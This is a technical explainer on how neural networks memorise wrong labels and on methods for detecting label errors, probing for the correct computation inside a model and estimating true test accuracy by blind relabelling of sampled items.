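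During the memorisation phase, the network memorises right answers individually, just as it does wrong ones, so loss or margin early in training can't reliably separate the two. Stopping early would end training before the network had learned the rule. Accuracy before memorisation would also greatly underestimate how well the network eventually performs, because it would stay low on every problem the network memorised before learning to solve it. Researchers have mostly studied grokking on small artificial tasks, and the close match that Kang and colleagues found suggests that grokking played little part in their fine-tuning runs.

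### Why systematic errors look clean

All of these scores detect labels that disagree with a pattern in the rest of the data. Under the snow rule, every snowy fox has the same wrong label. The network may classify them as foxes at first, because they share most features with other foxes. But 90 pictures share the "fox in snow" pattern, and the network can learn it much as it would learn a real class of that size. Their losses then fall early and their margins become positive, as with correct labels. If a careful annotator had labelled one snowy fox correctly, the scores would probably flag that label as an error.

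This kind of reversal may have happened in one class of Clothing1M. Pickler and colleagues used 149 images that were correctly given that label and 1,185 that were wrongly given it. Most of the 25 methods did no better than random choice on this class. Planted examples don't solve the problem because their labels follow no pattern, so a threshold based on them reflects only isolated errors.

Removing the errors that these scores find can make a test score more misleading. The earlier test set had 1,000 examples, with 50 random errors and 50 systematic ones. The model repeated 45 of the systematic errors and corrected the other 5, and its score was 90.0% against a clean accuracy of 90.8%. Suppose a detector finds all 50 random errors and none of the systematic ones, and the developers drop the examples it finds. On the remaining 950 examples, the model matches $855+45=900$ recorded labels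 and $855+5=860$ true ones. The score rises to 94.7% while clean accuracy is 90.5%, so the score now overstates the model's accuracy by more than four points, even though the test set has half as many errors.

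## Looking for the correct answer inside the model

When a model outputs the memorised false sum 3012 + 2473 = 7143, it may no longer work out the true answer, 5485, or it may still work it out and then replace it with the memorised one. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look at the model's internal activity to find out which happens. If the correct calculation survives, that would help explain why memorising false sums barely reduced the accuracy of Du and colleagues' model on new sums.

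### Linear probes and the logit lens

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations without changing the network. It scores each class with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the class with the highest score. If the probe can predict the true class of examples it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about that class in a form that is easy to extract.

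The logit lens requires no training. In a transformer, each layer adds to the values in a shared list of numbers, and a final step converts the list into a score for every possible token. The logit lens applies this final step after an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if the remaining layers added nothing.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to remove or alter the information and see whether the output changes. A good probe result also means little without a comparison, for example with the same probe on an untrained network, because a photograph of a fox already contains enough information to identify the fox.

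### Correct digits in the middle layers

Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the false sums that their four-layer model had memorised, and looked at the first digit of the answer. At layer 2, the lens gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. By the final layer, it gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised digit about 100% of the time.

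They used the logit lens here because a linear probe could score well even if it found no correct calculation. The first digit of the answer is the sum of the two leading digits, plus one if the lower digits carry. A carry occurs about half the time, so a probe that had only memorised the sum of each pair of leading digits would be right about 50% of the time. The logit lens can't memorise anything, but the model could reach 50% at layer 2 by adding the leading digits and ignoring the carry. The result therefore suggests that the model begins the correct calculation on corrupted sums, but not that it finishes.

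Another test suggests that the rest of the calculation still works. When the researchers gave the model the correct first digit, it produced the remaining digits almost perfectly, although its training data contained only the false answer.

Some questions combine two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A linear probe at layer 5 of an eight-layer model found the correct person for more than 30% of the corrupted questions of this kind, compared with 5% for guessing. With 5% noise there were only 320 corrupted questions, and the researchers kept a fifth of them for testing the probe. The standard error is therefore about six percentage points, which still leaves the probe's accuracy far above chance.

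The researchers also trained a larger model on the sums, using the Qwen2.5 design with half a billion parameters. They trained it from scratch, as they had the smaller models. The correct digit again appeared in earlier layers, and the memorised digit replaced it in later ones.

### Removing the intermediate result

To answer the question about Adam correctly, a model first has to work out that his mentor is Drew. It could recall a memorised false answer without identifying Drew, because it could store that answer directly under the question.

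Du and colleagues tested whether the memorised answers depended on the mentor anyway. They trained linear probes to identify the mentor from a layer's activations, then removed the components the probes relied on. They repeated this until a newly trained probe identified the mentor less than 10% of the time, then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations. The memorised answers became substantially less likely, especially after changes to layer 2. The probability of correct answers to new questions fell even more.

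This is stronger evidence than a probe result because changing the information changed the output. But the evidence is about the mentor, not the correct final answer. The model could compute the correct final answer without using it.

The researchers also disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Disabling the heads that read the leading digits made the model much worse at new sums but harmed its recall of false answers less. Disabling the heads that read the second digits weakened recall about as much as disabling the first group did, but barely affected accuracy on new sums. The memorised answers therefore seem to depend on several parts of the input at once, so losing one part doesn't erase them.

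In the model's upper layers, memorisation changed how neurons responded to particular sums. One neuron was normally active for totals of 2,000 to 4,000 and 7,000 to 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the model had memorised 6108. On this sum, the neuron's activation was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, though its overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. When the researchers put activations from before memorisation back into the final model, recall of the false answers fell sharply and accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

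### Recovering a rule from 80% wrong labels

The models in Du and colleagues' experiments still answered new examples well. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* instead looked for a correct rule in the two-layer networks trained on sums modulo 113, which had memorised so many wrong answers that they did badly on new sums.

Each neuron in such a network has one weight for every possible first number $a$, second number $b$ and answer $k$. When the training answers are correct, each of these three sets of weights tends to form a wave. Waves suit the task because modular sums go round in a circle, like hours on a clock. Suppose the three waves complete $\omega$ cycles over the 113 numbers and have starting points $\varphi_a$, $\varphi_b$ and $\varphi_c$. If the neuron squares its input, its contribution to the score for answer $k$ includes a term proportional to

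$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\omega(a+b-k)}{113}+\varphi_a+\varphi_b-\varphi_c\right).$$

If $\varphi_a+\varphi_b=\varphi_c$, this term is largest when $k$ is the correct answer. Neurons with different frequencies all contribute most to that answer, and their contributions to the other answers largely cancel.

Most of the networks in the study used ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero instead of squaring them. No exact solution is known for these networks, but their strongest waves roughly followed the same rule. The researchers therefore split each neuron's weights into waves and deleted all but the dominant frequency. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. A network built from the deleted parts mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

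The filter supplies some of the solution by forcing every neuron into a form that suits modular addition, but it doesn't set the starting points of the waves. In an untrained network, these would be unrelated, so the useful terms should cancel out. Training must therefore have put much of the rule into the weights, even though the unfiltered network's answers didn't reflect it.

The gain was smaller in a transformer trained on the same task. Keeping the 20 strongest frequencies in its final step raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered $M$, the share of wrong labels it reproduced, from 100% to 36.8%. Filtering also improved two-layer networks trained on entirely correct sums, so improvement alone doesn't prove that a network has memorised errors.

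The frequency filter can't be used on a fox classifier, because nobody knows what mathematical form the classifier's correct calculation should take. The researchers therefore tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge. It ranks neurons by the largest contribution each could make to an answer, then keeps the number of top-ranked neurons that gives the best accuracy on correctly labelled validation examples. This improved test accuracy, especially when few labels were wrong, but much less than the frequency filter did.

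Applying the frequency filter to the selected neurons didn't close the gap either. The rule seems to be spread across many neurons that also help store wrong answers, so deleting whole neurons either removes part of the rule or leaves some of the wrong answers in place.

### Image networks that have lost accuracy

*Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* addresses the same question for image classifiers. Researchers working on linear probes had previously avoided networks that fit random labels because they thought the measurements would be "entirely meaningless".

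The study's probe groups the training images by recorded label and finds the main directions in which each group's activations vary. It then assigns a new image to the group whose directions best match the image's activations. The probe never uses the true labels. The table shows clean test accuracy in per cent, first for the network's output and then for the probe on the best layer.

| Network and data | 20% of labels randomised | 40% | 60% | 80% |
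|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 |

These gains are slightly too high because the researchers picked the best layer by its test accuracy. A larger problem is that the probe can learn the classes itself. With 80% of MNIST labels randomised, about 28% of the images labelled "8" are eights, and each other digit makes up only about 8%. A simple classifier that detects what a group has in common can find the eights even if the network has learned nothing.

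The researchers checked this by applying the probe to untrained networks with random weights. Even on these, the probe beat the trained networks' own output, except when few labels were wrong. It usually did better still on at least one layer of the trained network, which suggests that training had added useful information. It did not do better for MNIST with 80% randomised labels, so the rise from 32.1% to 83.4% is not evidence that the network had learned to recognise digits.

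The table also covers only new images, and a probe may do well on those without recovering the true labels of memorised ones. For AlexNet with 20% randomised labels, the probe gained almost ten points on new images but gave the true class for only 0.15% of the wrongly labelled training images. For the fully connected MNIST network, the probe gave the true class for 77.6% of the wrongly labelled training images when 20% of the labels were randomised, but only 7.8% when 80% were.

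When the researchers built the probe from the true labels instead, it recovered over 99% of them for AlexNet. We can learn little about memorised images from this, because the probe was built using the true labels of those same images. Its results on new images are more informative. On MNIST, it reached 95% test accuracy even when the network had trained on entirely random labels, and for every network tested, it did better on at least one trained layer than on the untrained network.

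The researchers also used the original probe to relabel the training data, then trained the networks further. This helped several networks, particularly at high noise levels. But when 20% of the labels were randomised in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the probe for AlexNet corrected 5.9% of the wrong labels and replaced 24.5% of the right ones with wrong ones. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) follows up the possibility of repairing a trained network without retraining it from scratch. It also notes that the ability a probe finds may not come from the same mechanism as the network's own generalisation.

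All these image experiments used random label errors. If annotators had labelled every snowy fox "dog", a probe built from the recorded labels would learn the same mistake. A probe built from true labels might separate the foxes from the dogs, but anyone who had true labels could find the errors by comparing the two sets of labels.

### Fisher rank inflation

Memorisation can also leave a trace in the pushes that training examples exert on a network's weights, because isolated errors push in more varied directions than correct labels do. *Fisher Rank Inflation* measures how widely the pushes on the final layer are spread, using their effective rank. If $p_k$ is the share of the variation between examples that lies along direction $k$, then

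$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\right).$$

Four equally important directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction accounts for 70% of the variation and the other three for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6. "Fisher" refers to the Fisher information matrix, which researchers can estimate from the same pushes.

The researchers trained ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. The effective rank rose as the network began to memorise wrong labels and fell after it had fitted them. The average peak was 28.9 with correct labels, 62.7 with 20% symmetric noise and 97.1 with 60%. But with human errors in about 40% of the labels, the peak was only 59.4, lower than with 20% symmetric noise. The peak therefore can't be used to estimate the noise rate unless the kind of noise is known. Human errors may raise the rank less because people tend to confuse the same pairs of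 classes.

The researchers removed one image at a time and recalculated the effective rank at its peak to see which images caused the rise. In runs with 50% symmetric noise, wrongly labelled images made up 69% to 96% of the 100 largest contributors, depending on the network and dataset. With the human errors, they made up 94%. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed little, so the measure wasn't simply picking out difficult images.

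Ordinary loss was still better at finding the errors. In one run on each of three combinations of network and dataset, it ranked a random wrongly labelled image above a random rightly labelled one 74% to 87% of the time, compared with 62% to 75% for the contribution to effective rank. In all three, ranking by loss also put more errors in the top 100 images. The researchers present effective rank as a sign of memorisation, not as a general detector of wrong labels.

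The rise in effective rank also can't be used as it stands to decide when to stop training. With human errors in the labels, the rise began an average of 29 epochs before test accuracy had fallen three points from its best value. But the researchers defined the start as the point where the effective rank had made 20% of its eventual rise, which can be calculated only after training has finished. For a vision transformer, the average start ranged from 22 epochs before the drop in accuracy to seven epochs after it, depending on the thresholds.

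## Why rare, hard and ambiguous examples look mislabelled

A correct label can be as hard to learn as a wrong one. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 foxes in a training set are red and one is white. Early in training, a network may well classify the white fox as a dog, because nothing else in the data connects white fur with "fox". The network has to learn this label as an exception, so the loss stays high and the margin low until late in training, as they would for an isolated wrong label. A developer who removes every example with this pattern may remove the only white fox.

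### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for how far a model's answer on a training example depends on having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a practical way to estimate it. For training example $i$,

$$\text{mem}(i)=P[h(x_i)=\tilde y_i\mid i\text{ in training}]-P[h(x_i)=\tilde y_i\mid i\text{ left out}],$$

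where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. The score is near zero if models predict the recorded label without having seen the example, and near one if they predict it only after training on it. Unlike $M$, it describes a single example and applies to right labels as well as wrong ones.

These invented figures show how a right label and a wrong one can get the same score:

| | White fox labelled "fox" | Red fox labelled "rabbit" |
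|---|---|---|
| Models predicting the recorded label, example in training | 96% | 96% |
| Models predicting the recorded label, example left out | 6% | 6% |
| Memorisation score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Usual prediction when left out | "dog" | "fox" |

The models predict another class in both cases, so the last row doesn't show which label is wrong. Somebody has to look at the pictures to find out.

Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. About 2,800 of the networks had trained on any given image and 1,200 had not, so comparing the two groups gives the image's score with a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points. A shortcut that retrained only the last layer was 720 times faster but found 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with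 18,099 for the full method. The earlier layers came from a network trained on every image, so their features already reflected the labels.

In expectation, the average score equals the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new examples, so a high average is not evidence of bad labels. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy has an average score of about 0.24, even if every label is right.

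*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* points out that similar examples can also lower each other's scores. If the training set has two copies of a fox labelled "rabbit", a model that trains without one copy can still learn the label from the other. With random 70% subsets, each copy would score about 0.3, because the other copy is also missing 30% of the time. The 90 snowy foxes labelled "dog" would score close to zero. The score therefore picks out isolated examples, whether or not their labels are correct, and misses systematic labelling errors.

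### Feldman's long-tail argument

Feldman argues that a learner often has to memorise rare examples, and some wrong labels along with them, to get close to the lowest possible error. The argument makes four assumptions about the data and the learner:

- Each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as white foxes or foxes seen from behind, and rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data.
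- The learner doesn't know beforehand how common each subpopulation is.
- It can't reliably predict the label of a subpopulation until it has seen an example.
- Its prediction for a training example tends to carry over to the rest of that subpopulation.

A subpopulation that appears exactly once among $n$ training examples may make up about $1/n$ of all data, in which case fitting its label improves predictions on about $1/n$ of new examples. It may also be far rarer, in which case fitting the label gains almost nothing. One appearance isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the learner does best to fit the label either way.

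When all labels are correct, each such label that the learner fails to fit raises its expected error by

$$\tau_1=\frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. This is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

One of Feldman's examples uses a training set of 10,000. Half of the data comes from 5,000 subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each, and the other half from 50 million subpopulations with a frequency of 1 in 100 million each. About 1,840 of the more common subpopulations and 5,000 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training set. Those 1,840 account for 18.4% of new examples, so in a task with two classes, a learner that guessed their labels instead of fitting them would lose about nine percentage points of accuracy. Fitting the 5,000 very rare ones barely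 improves accuracy, but the learner can't tell the two groups apart from the training data.

The loss is also large for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. Failing to fit them raises the error about seven percentage points above the lowest possible error, which is about 15%.

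The argument extends to wrong labels if a lone example's recorded label is still the one most likely to be right. Suppose it has an 80% chance of being right and the next most likely class has 10%. Not fitting it then adds $0.7\tau_1$ to the expected error, so the learner should fit all such labels even though a fifth of them are wrong. This doesn't justify memorising "rabbit" for an ordinary red fox, because the learner can infer the right label from hundreds of other red foxes.

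### Objections and tests

The assumptions may not describe a given dataset. Feldman proves that ignoring lone examples adds negligible error if no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how well such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. The fourth assumption also fails for the method described earlier that fits each wrong label with a narrow spike, because changing its answer at one training point barely affects its answers nearby.

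A high score may also reflect a weakness in the model rather than a rare example. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues warn in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that a model can reach zero training loss by memorising examples instead of learning the true function. A better model might not need to memorise the same examples.

Arpit and colleagues concluded in 2017 that memorisation isn't necessary for learning, because techniques such as dropout made networks worse at fitting random labels without greatly reducing their accuracy on real ones. Feldman replies that with nearly all of these techniques, the networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. They must therefore have memorised many real labels. Only two techniques lowered training accuracy to about 97%, and with those, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower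 test accuracy.

Results from differentially private training give some support to Feldman's view. This training limits the effect of any one example on the model, so the model can't memorise individual labels. In results Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN. But private training also adds random noise, which may explain part of the drop.

Feldman and Zhang tested the idea by removing memorised examples and retraining. Removing the roughly 32% of ImageNet training images with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The high-scoring images therefore helped test accuracy more than average, although they included outliers and wrong labels. The experiment measured only the net effect of removing them all, so removing just the wrongly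 labelled images might still have raised accuracy.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tested Feldman's argument in 2026 by penalising memorisation during training. The penalty raised accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset but didn't help when the researchers trained on small fractions of the images. On ImageNet-LT, which has very few training images for some classes, the network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Both results fit the argument, since memorisation should matter most where examples are scarce.

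The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, but by less on a version of the test set without copies of training images. Part of the apparent benefit of memorisation on CIFAR-100 therefore came from these copies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

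Rare examples also cause problems for methods that correct for label noise. Liu proved that two popular corrections to the loss usually improve on memorising the noisy labels when an input is common, but have a substantial chance of doing worse when it is rare.

### Influence on test predictions

A memorised label is useful if it helps the model with other pictures. Feldman and Zhang measure this with the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$:

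$$\text{infl}(i,j)=P[h(x'_j)=\tilde y'_j\mid i\text{ in training}]-P[h(x'_j)=\tilde y'_j\mid i\text{ left out}].$$

The formula is the same as for the memorisation score, except that the prediction is for a test example, so the same set of trained networks can be used to compute both.

Suppose the test set contains another white fox, and models label it correctly 60% of the time if they trained on the first one and 10% if they didn't. The influence is 0.5, which is good evidence that the first fox's label is right. In contrast, training on the red fox labelled "rabbit" might lower models' accuracy on a similar red fox from 99% to 97%, an influence of −0.02.

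Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image with the same recorded label, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. The two images in a pair usually looked alike. Of the 888 CIFAR-100 test images in these pairs, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image, as one would expect if many subpopulations appear just once in training.

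They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, at most 2% of the data. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series, so some of this effect came from duplicates. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were not from the same series.

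A lack of influence doesn't show that a label is wrong. At most 1,015 (about 6%) of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with scores above 0.25 were in a high-influence pair. The rest can't all be errors, and many may be correct examples of something that doesn't appear in a test set of 10,000 images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, also notes that not every memorised example has a significant effect on a test example.

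### When test examples carry the same wrong label

Influence is measured against the recorded test labels, so a wrong training label can look useful if the test set contains the same error. If the test set contains a near-copy of the mislabelled red fox, also labelled "rabbit", the training picture may raise agreement with that test label from 5% to 75%. That is an influence of 0.7, higher than the white fox's. Measured against the true label, its influence would be strongly negative.

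*E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect across a whole test set. The researchers collected 328,000 photographs of data-centre hardware, such as drives and memory modules. They used models to label the training images, while people labelled the test images, which also had model-made labels. The researchers normally keep near-duplicates of test images out of training. When they put these back, 37% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set.

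Accuracy rose by 3.0 points against the model-made test labels and by less than 0.1 against the human ones. If the whole gain came from images with duplicates, agreement with the model-made labels on those images rose by about eight percentage points. Lobandi and colleagues explain that a network that has memorised a near-duplicate reproduces its model-made label, whether or not the label is correct. They added the duplicates all at once, so the experiment doesn't measure the influence of individual images, but it shows why influence estimates need test labels from an independent source.

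Independent test labels aren't enough for the snowy foxes. Leaving out one picture changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same mistake from the other 89. You would have to leave out the whole group, and to do that you must already suspect it.

### Human errors fall on harder pictures

People make more labelling mistakes on confusing pictures. If wrong labels were spread at random instead, most would land on ordinary pictures, where they stand out. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* studied this by having Mechanical Turk workers relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, pair these human labels with the official ones, which serve as the true labels.

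Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, as were 9% of the labels chosen by majority vote. A "worst" version, which uses a wrong label if any of the three workers gave one, has 40.2% wrong labels. CIFAR-100N, where one worker labelled each image, also has 40.2% wrong labels.

These figures are calculated as if every official label were correct. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, but all three matched the official label on only 59.79%. On the other 240 or so images where they agreed, they independently chose the same label and it differed from the official one. On some of these images, the official label may be the wrong one.

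To test whether labelling errors depended on the image, the researchers used a network's internal features to divide each true class into five groups of similar images. The pattern of errors differed clearly between groups for human labels, but was almost the same in all five for artificial class-dependent noise. A statistical test gave a p-value of about $10^{-36}$. This is probably too small, because the test's ten repetitions reused the same images, but the difference is also clear from the error rates.

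In CIFAR-100N, workers confused snakes and worms about 20% of the time. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A network that learned the most common label for those three classes would be wrong without memorising anything.

Human errors also did more damage than artificial ones in CIFAR-10N. With ordinary training, majority-vote labels lowered test accuracy by about five points, from 92.9% to 87.8%, while artificial errors with the same rates of confusion between classes lowered it by less than one point. For the "worst" labels, accuracy was nine points lower with human errors than with artificial ones. The size of this difference depended on the dataset and the training method. It was only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and it nearly disappeared on both datasets with DivideMix, a method designed for noisy labels.

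*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* also reports that networks memorised the human errors more easily than the artificial ones, and suggests this is because annotators tend to mislabel misleading or ambiguous images. How early a network fits a label is therefore a less reliable way to tell wrong labels from correct labels on difficult images.

*Fisher Rank Inflation*, a more recent paper, supports the same conclusion. On human labelling errors in CIFAR-10N, a randomly chosen mislabelled image contributed more to the effective rank than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 60.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mislabelled images were still strongly over-represented among those with the largest contributions, so the measure can find some clear mistakes even though it separates the two groups poorly overall.

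### Questions with several defensible answers

Some CIFAR-100 pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Both are in the picture, so the disagreement comes from allowing only one label. If a model predicts "man" before training on the picture and "flatfish" afterwards, the picture gets a high memorisation score even though neither label is wrong.

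Language can be ambiguous in the same way. Chew and colleagues give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. They also developed a statistical check of whether a task behaves as if it has one correct answer for all annotators or an answer that differs between them.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate differences of opinion from inconsistency. In Lobandi and colleagues' study, two annotators chose the same class for 74.0% of 1,057 images, while a single annotator made the same choice twice for 84.0% of 500 images. Some of the disagreement between people therefore comes from individual inconsistency. More than half of the disagreement was about whether an image belonged to any of the 24 hardware classes, which suggests that clearer class definitions might help.

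Ambiguity didn't explain all of the models' mistakes. The best classifier trained on the dataset matched 65.0% of all human test labels, and still only 77.1% of those on which two annotators agreed. Some of the 12-point difference may also arise because images that people agree on are easier for models.

When several answers are defensible, $M$, $R$ and clean accuracy depend on what we count as correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images have two defensible answers, and each image is labelled by one annotator, who chooses the more popular answer 60% of the time. A model gets 855 of the other 900 images right and always gives the more popular answer on the 100. It scores 91.5% against the recorded labels, 95.5% if either answer counts, and 95.0% if the ambiguous images are left out. A model that got the same 855 right but always gave the less popular answer on the 100 would score 89.5% against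 the recorded labels and the same as the first model under the other two rules.

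## Relabelling part of the test set to estimate true accuracy

The recorded labels alone can't reveal a systematic error, so someone has to relabel some of the test items. A few hundred are often enough for a useful estimate of true accuracy, as long as they include items where the model agrees with the recorded label.

### Drawing and relabelling the sample

1. Remove test items that recur in the training set, including near-copies, and recalculate the score on the rest.
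2. Write down what belongs in each class, with rules for borderline cases.
3. Divide the remaining items into agreements, where the prediction matches the recorded label, and disagreements. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Shuffle the two samples together and ask at least two people to label every item independently. They should see neither the recorded label nor the prediction, and they should be able to answer "none of these", "more than one" or "unsure".
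5. Settle any differences between them before revealing the recorded labels and predictions.
6. Compare the predictions with the new labels, weighting each group by its share of the test set.

Larson and Leach explain that standard tools for finding duplicate images can miss many near-copies because small differences between two scans of a page are often enough to prevent a match.

Reviewers should work blind because seeing a label can influence their answer. In a 2021 study of benchmarks, Northcutt and colleagues showed reviewers the recorded label and an algorithm's suggestion, and asked whether the image showed one, both or neither. On the same flagged ImageNet images, crowd workers preferred the suggestion for 24.7% and experts for 17.7%. Experts answered "neither" for 10.6% of the images, compared with 6.4% for crowd workers. Experts also spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with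 five for crowd workers, so the two groups may have differed because of care and knowledge as well as the suggestion's influence.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items after duplicates are removed, and the model matches the recorded label on 9,500 of them, for a score of 95.0%. Reviewers relabel all 500 disagreements and a random sample of 400 agreements. They find that the model was right in 200 of the disagreements and that the recorded label was wrong in 24 of the 400 agreements (6%).

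When the model agrees with a wrong label, the model is wrong too. About 94% of the 9,500 agreements are therefore correct predictions, and

$$\text{clean accuracy}\approx\frac{9{,}500\times0.94+200}{10{,}000}=91.3\%.$$

The reviewers checked every disagreement, so the sampling error comes only from the agreements. The 95% interval is

$$\pm1.96\times0.95\times\sqrt{\frac{0.06\times0.94}{400}}\approx\pm2.2\text{ points}.$$

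Clean accuracy is therefore probably between 89.1% and 93.5%, and the score of 95.0% is too high.

If the reviewers had checked only the disagreements, they would have credited the model with the 200 items it got right and left the 9,500 agreements unchecked. The estimated accuracy would have been 97.0%, further from the truth than the original score. Checking only disagreements can only raise the measured accuracy, because every error the model has learned is among the agreements.

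Checking only the labels that a model disagrees with finds errors at a higher rate than checking labels at random, but complete relabellings show that it can miss many of them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a complete relabelling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as a test set. ResNet-50 disagreed with the recorded label on about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% overall. By these figures, the disagreements contained only about $0.25\times0.28/0.111=63\%$ of the wrong labels, and ResNet-50 agreed with the rest. On RVL-CDIP, the scanned pages whose labels Larson and Leach checked in full, the disagreements contained only 23.5% to 38.4% of the faulty or unsure labels, depending on the model.

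When selecting only images that every model gets wrong, using more models raises the share of selected images with wrong labels, but can also miss more of the wrong labels in the test set. In one of Guo's tests, 61% of the ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers got wrong had wrong labels, but these were only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

Checking every disagreement is also a poor use of reviewers' time if the aim is to estimate accuracy. In the worked example, disagreements make up only 5% of the test set, so uncertainty about them adds little to the uncertainty in the overall estimate. The reviewers relabelled 900 items. If they had relabelled about 810 agreements and 90 disagreements, the interval would have been about ±1.6 points. Even 900 items drawn at random from the whole test set would have given about ±1.8 points.

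Even if all 400 sampled agreements had been correct, the error rate among all agreements could still be as high as about $3/400=0.75\%$, at the 95% confidence level.

### Choosing items with confident learning

Reviewers who want to repair a test set, and not just estimate accuracy, need to find as many wrong labels as they can. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to search for benchmark errors, ranks the items most worth checking. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe how it works:

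1. Divide the data into parts, for instance four. For each part, train a model on the others and record the probability it gives each class for every example. No example's own label then influences its probabilities.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" among examples recorded as dogs.
3. Count an example as a likely dog if its probability of "dog" reaches that threshold. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, use the most probable one.
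4. Make a table of recorded labels against likely classes, and scale each row to the number of examples with that recorded label. The entries off the diagonal estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
5. Flag the examples counted off the diagonal, or rank all examples by how far the recorded label trails its strongest rival and flag as many as the table predicts.

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 for "dog" and 0.70 for "fox". A picture labelled "fox" counts as a likely dog if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.88 and "fox" 0.08. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.20, the picture counts as neither, even though the model predicts "dog", because both probabilities are below their thresholds. Setting a separate threshold for each class allows for a model that is generally more confident about some classes than others.

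Suppose that, of 1,000 pictures recorded as foxes, 600 are counted as likely foxes, 60 as likely dogs, and 340 are not counted in any class. Scaling the counts from 660 pictures up to all 1,000 gives an estimate of $1{,}000\times60/660\approx91$ dogs recorded as foxes.

The paper proves that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-dependent and examples of each class receive that class's label more often than examples of any other class do. The result still holds when the probabilities contain errors, provided that they stay on the correct side of the thresholds.

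Systematic errors can break these conditions. Each model in step 1 trains on most of the 90 snowy foxes labelled "dog", so the remaining foxes pass the threshold for "dog" and the table counts their labels as correct. Training on separate data prevents a model from memorising an example's own label, but the model can still learn the same mistake from similar examples.

Confident learning is therefore useful for deciding what to review first, but the unflagged items still need a random sample.

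### Correcting the score with a matrix of error rates

Instead of relabelling items from a particular test set, one can correct the score using known error rates. Let $T_{jk}$ be the probability that an example of true class $j$ has the recorded label $k$. Let $N_{ak}$ be the number of test examples with prediction $a$ and recorded label $k$, and $J_{aj}$ the unknown number with prediction $a$ and true class $j$. If the model's errors and the label errors are independent once the true class is known, then on average

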